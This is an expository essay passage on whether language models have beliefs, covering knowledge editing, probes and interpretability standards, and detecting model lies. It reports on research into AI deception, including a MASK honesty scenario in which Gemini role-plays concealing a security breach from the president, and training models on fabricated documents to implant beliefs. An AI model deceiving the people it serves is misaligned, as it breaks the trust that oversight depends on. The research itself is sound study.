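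Researchers can try the same thing on a language model by altering a fact and checking the related answers, which they call knowledge editing or model editing. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a well-known experiment by Meng and colleagues on the model GPT-J:

1. Give the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which it responds "Paris". Record its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer along the way.
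2. Run it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that it no longer responds "Paris".
3. Put back the original activations in one place at a time, and see where this restores "Paris".
4. Adjust the parameters at the most important place until the model responds "Rome".

The third step pointed to a layer in the middle of the network, as well as to the very end of the calculation, which one would expect to matter. After the edit, the model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. Changing one entry in a lookup table would not have this effect, so the model seems to have used the same stored information for more than one kind of answer.

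In later tests, the edited model did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also seemed sensitive to particular words, since models handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Chalmers concludes that the method doesn't appear to reveal a robust representation of the proposition.

These failures may have occurred because the model stored separate associations from the tower to the city and from the city to the tower, or because the edit changed only part of what the model used. People have similar gaps. Someone may know that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou but be unable to recall which country Ouagadougou is in. The edited model's failure with "Rome has a tower called" therefore doesn't prove that the original model didn't know where the tower was, but it does suggest that the knowledge was less unified than one sentence about it implies.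 GPT-J is also a small model by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how the best models store facts.

Researchers can also try to change what a model believes by writing many documents about an imaginary world in which some claim is true, then training the model on them. Smith and colleagues report that a 2025 case study by Slocum and colleagues found that this sometimes fails to implant the belief, particularly if the claim is implausible. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers have to test whether it worked by questioning the model as they would about any other belief.

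If editing one stored item changes only one answer, the model has an entry like one in a lookup table, but if the edit changes nearly everything that ought to depend on the fact, it is natural to say that the model knew the fact. Most of the reported cases fall in between.

### Finding whole thoughts inside a model

Editing tests one fact at a time, and only facts that a researcher has thought of. Chalmers wants to explain what an AI system does in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot. He calls this more ambitious project *propositional interpretability*.

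He argues that finding the concepts in a model is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition is also not enough without knowing the system's attitude toward it. A system that represents a war as having started may believe that it has started or have that as a goal, and its developers would want to know which.

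Chalmers relates this to an older disagreement about interpreting people. Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about the person and asked them to "solve for the rest". Researchers who study a language model are closer to the position of Lewis's interpreter, because they can read all of the model's parameters and activations. Chalmers suggests they start from these computational facts and add facts about the environment where necessary.

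His long-term goal is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, part of it might read:

- Goal: to win this game.
- Judgment, with probability 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: to move the queen to f8.

A complete log may be impossible. Anyone who believes that Canberra is a capital arguably also believes that Canberra is a capital or the moon is made of cheese, along with infinitely many similar statements. Chalmers suggests recording only the thoughts that are active at the time, or the most important ones. In a neural network, activations would encode active thoughts, while the parameters would encode beliefs the system has but isn't using, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France.

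To write the log, we would need to know what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. The explanation-based criterion also depends on this, since it requires a state that represents the replay. Chalmers finds two main ideas in existing theories. One is *information*, where a state represents whatever it reliably accompanies. The other is *use*, where a state represents something by driving behaviour appropriate to it. Philosophers increasingly combine the two, because information works well for perception but badly for concepts like democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open.

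Researchers also combined evidence of information with evidence of use in a study of a network trained on the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small separate program that reads a network's activations, to tell whether a particular square held a black disc. The probe's success is evidence that the activations contain that information. When the researchers changed the activations to those for a white disc, the network made moves more appropriate to a white disc, which is evidence that it uses the information. Vafa and colleagues' experiments suggest that networks of this sort track the board less completely than such a result might imply, but a lookup table would not respond to the change in this way.

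Other methods provide only some of what a thought log would. Feng and colleagues used separate probes for names, countries and which name goes with which country, and could read off statements such as "Greg lives in Italy." A different technique picked out millions of features in one of Anthropic's models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But the feature represents the concept of the bridge, not a belief about it. The reasoning that models write out would be the easiest log to read, but it can misstate or omit what led to the answer.

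Chalmers doesn't think any of this requires a language of thought. He also leaves aside whether the system has a mind, as he does with his notion of quasi-belief. He is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70, in a generalized sense that doesn't make these states beliefs and desires. His project therefore offers ways to find out what a system represents, but not how much a representation must do to count as a belief.

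### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, do try to say how much is enough. They agree that on many accounts a believer needs no particular internal representation, but they look inside the model for practical reasons. A person's bets can show whether they think rain is likely, but a language model can't collect winnings and may have no desire for them. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter everything in a model and reset it after each trial, which they can't do with people.

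Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They propose four standards for it, and a model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the tag to be mostly right about things the model ought to know. One set of probes identified true sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" over 80 per cent of the time, on a list that included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the probes had apparently learned to detect something that was merely correlated with truth in the original list.

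*Coherence* requires the tag to treat related sentences consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give the same verdict on a sentence and its paraphrase. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the tag should mark exactly one of the two as true. A probe trained mainly on coherence gave fragile results. Many other properties are about as coherent as truth, such as being believed by most people in the West, so a coherent tag may track one of those instead.

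That example resembles the human simulator. Researchers have to train and test their probes on settled facts, and most people are right about those, so a probe that detects common opinion will pass the tests but fail on the questions people hoped to use it for.

*Uniformity* requires the tag to work in the same way for every subject, from cities to job candidates. There is weak evidence that models do not meet this requirement. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern of activations that distinguished true from false sentences could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein say that they require uniformity mainly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, they would allow that it had beliefs in some sense. Uniformity therefore seems to be necessary for measuring beliefs usefully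 rather than for having them.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the tag in deciding what to write. A model that is trying to deceive someone can also meet this requirement, because it needs true beliefs as much as an honest model does. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple before going out in the rain. If researchers shift its tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then chooses the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the belief. Marks and Tegmark tried a simpler test, altering such internal states while a model judged whether statements were true. Herrmann and Levinstein think a general test is much harder, because nobody knows enough about how a model's beliefs combine with everything else that affects its output.

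The use standard is the closest to the explanation-based criterion, and it does the most to exclude lookup tables. A table that stores the right answers to a million questions will be accurate and coherent, but it has no tag that could affect several answers. If a probe had access only to the number of the current entry, it would have to contain the answers itself to classify that entry as true or false.

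The probes in these studies date from 2022 to 2024, and their failures show that those methods hadn't found beliefs, not that the models had none. Herrmann and Levinstein also doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder have since come closer to doing so than Herrmann and Levinstein expected, at least for the best models and for one-off decisions.

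### When a prompt changes the belief

Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's predictive approach to belief, and suggest that an explicit internal representation might be enough for belief but isn't necessary. Programmers already use this approach when they decide that a model is confused because it thinks a project uses a different software tool, and correct the prompt.

Smith and colleagues find a predictive criterion for belief much harder to apply when they want to know whether a model is lying. One reason is that an observer usually needs to know two of beliefs, desires and actions to infer the third. A dog's desires are easy to guess, so its behaviour near an unattended sausage reveals a good deal about what it believes. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. A chatbot also does little except talk, so an observer can't catch it acting against its words. Smith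 and colleagues think that models working as agents may provide better evidence, since a model that edits files can do something that contradicts what it says.

The other reason is that a model's apparent beliefs depend heavily on context. Smith and colleagues gave Google's model Gemini instructions saying that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then identified itself as Qwen under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when they presented convincing evidence or used prompts similar to those people use to break a model's safeguards. Instructions to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the original instructions had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so it was not lying.

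They contrast this with a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, in which the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Gemini was told after MASK scenarios that it could stop roleplaying, it almost always returned to its usual identity. Here it seems to have believed all along that it was writing fiction.

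The predictive criterion handles both cases fairly well if we apply it to one conversation at a time. "It believes it is Qwen" gives the best predictions in the first case, and "it believes it is playing a part" gives the best predictions in the second. But researchers can then no longer call an answer a lie just because it contradicts what the model believed in another conversation.

One could try to find out what the model believes by looking for a state that stands for "I am Gemini" and checking whether it still affects anything while the model claims to be Qwen. But nobody could test this method without already knowing, in some cases, what the model believed.

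A consistent internal state may not exist. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with Block's table, where knowing how one lie is stored would not help anyone detect the next. They also give a more realistic example, a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way and exposes an enemy piece to attack by another. An opponent can use this pattern to predict the program's moves, but each attack may come from a separate search, and the program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks in general.

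Dennett's criterion lets us say that the program likes discovered attacks, because saying so helps predict its moves. The explanation-based criterion is more precise. In each search, the program works out that moving this knight will let the bishop take the queen, and this explains why it moves the knight. It knows that particular fact, but it may know nothing about discovered attacks in general.
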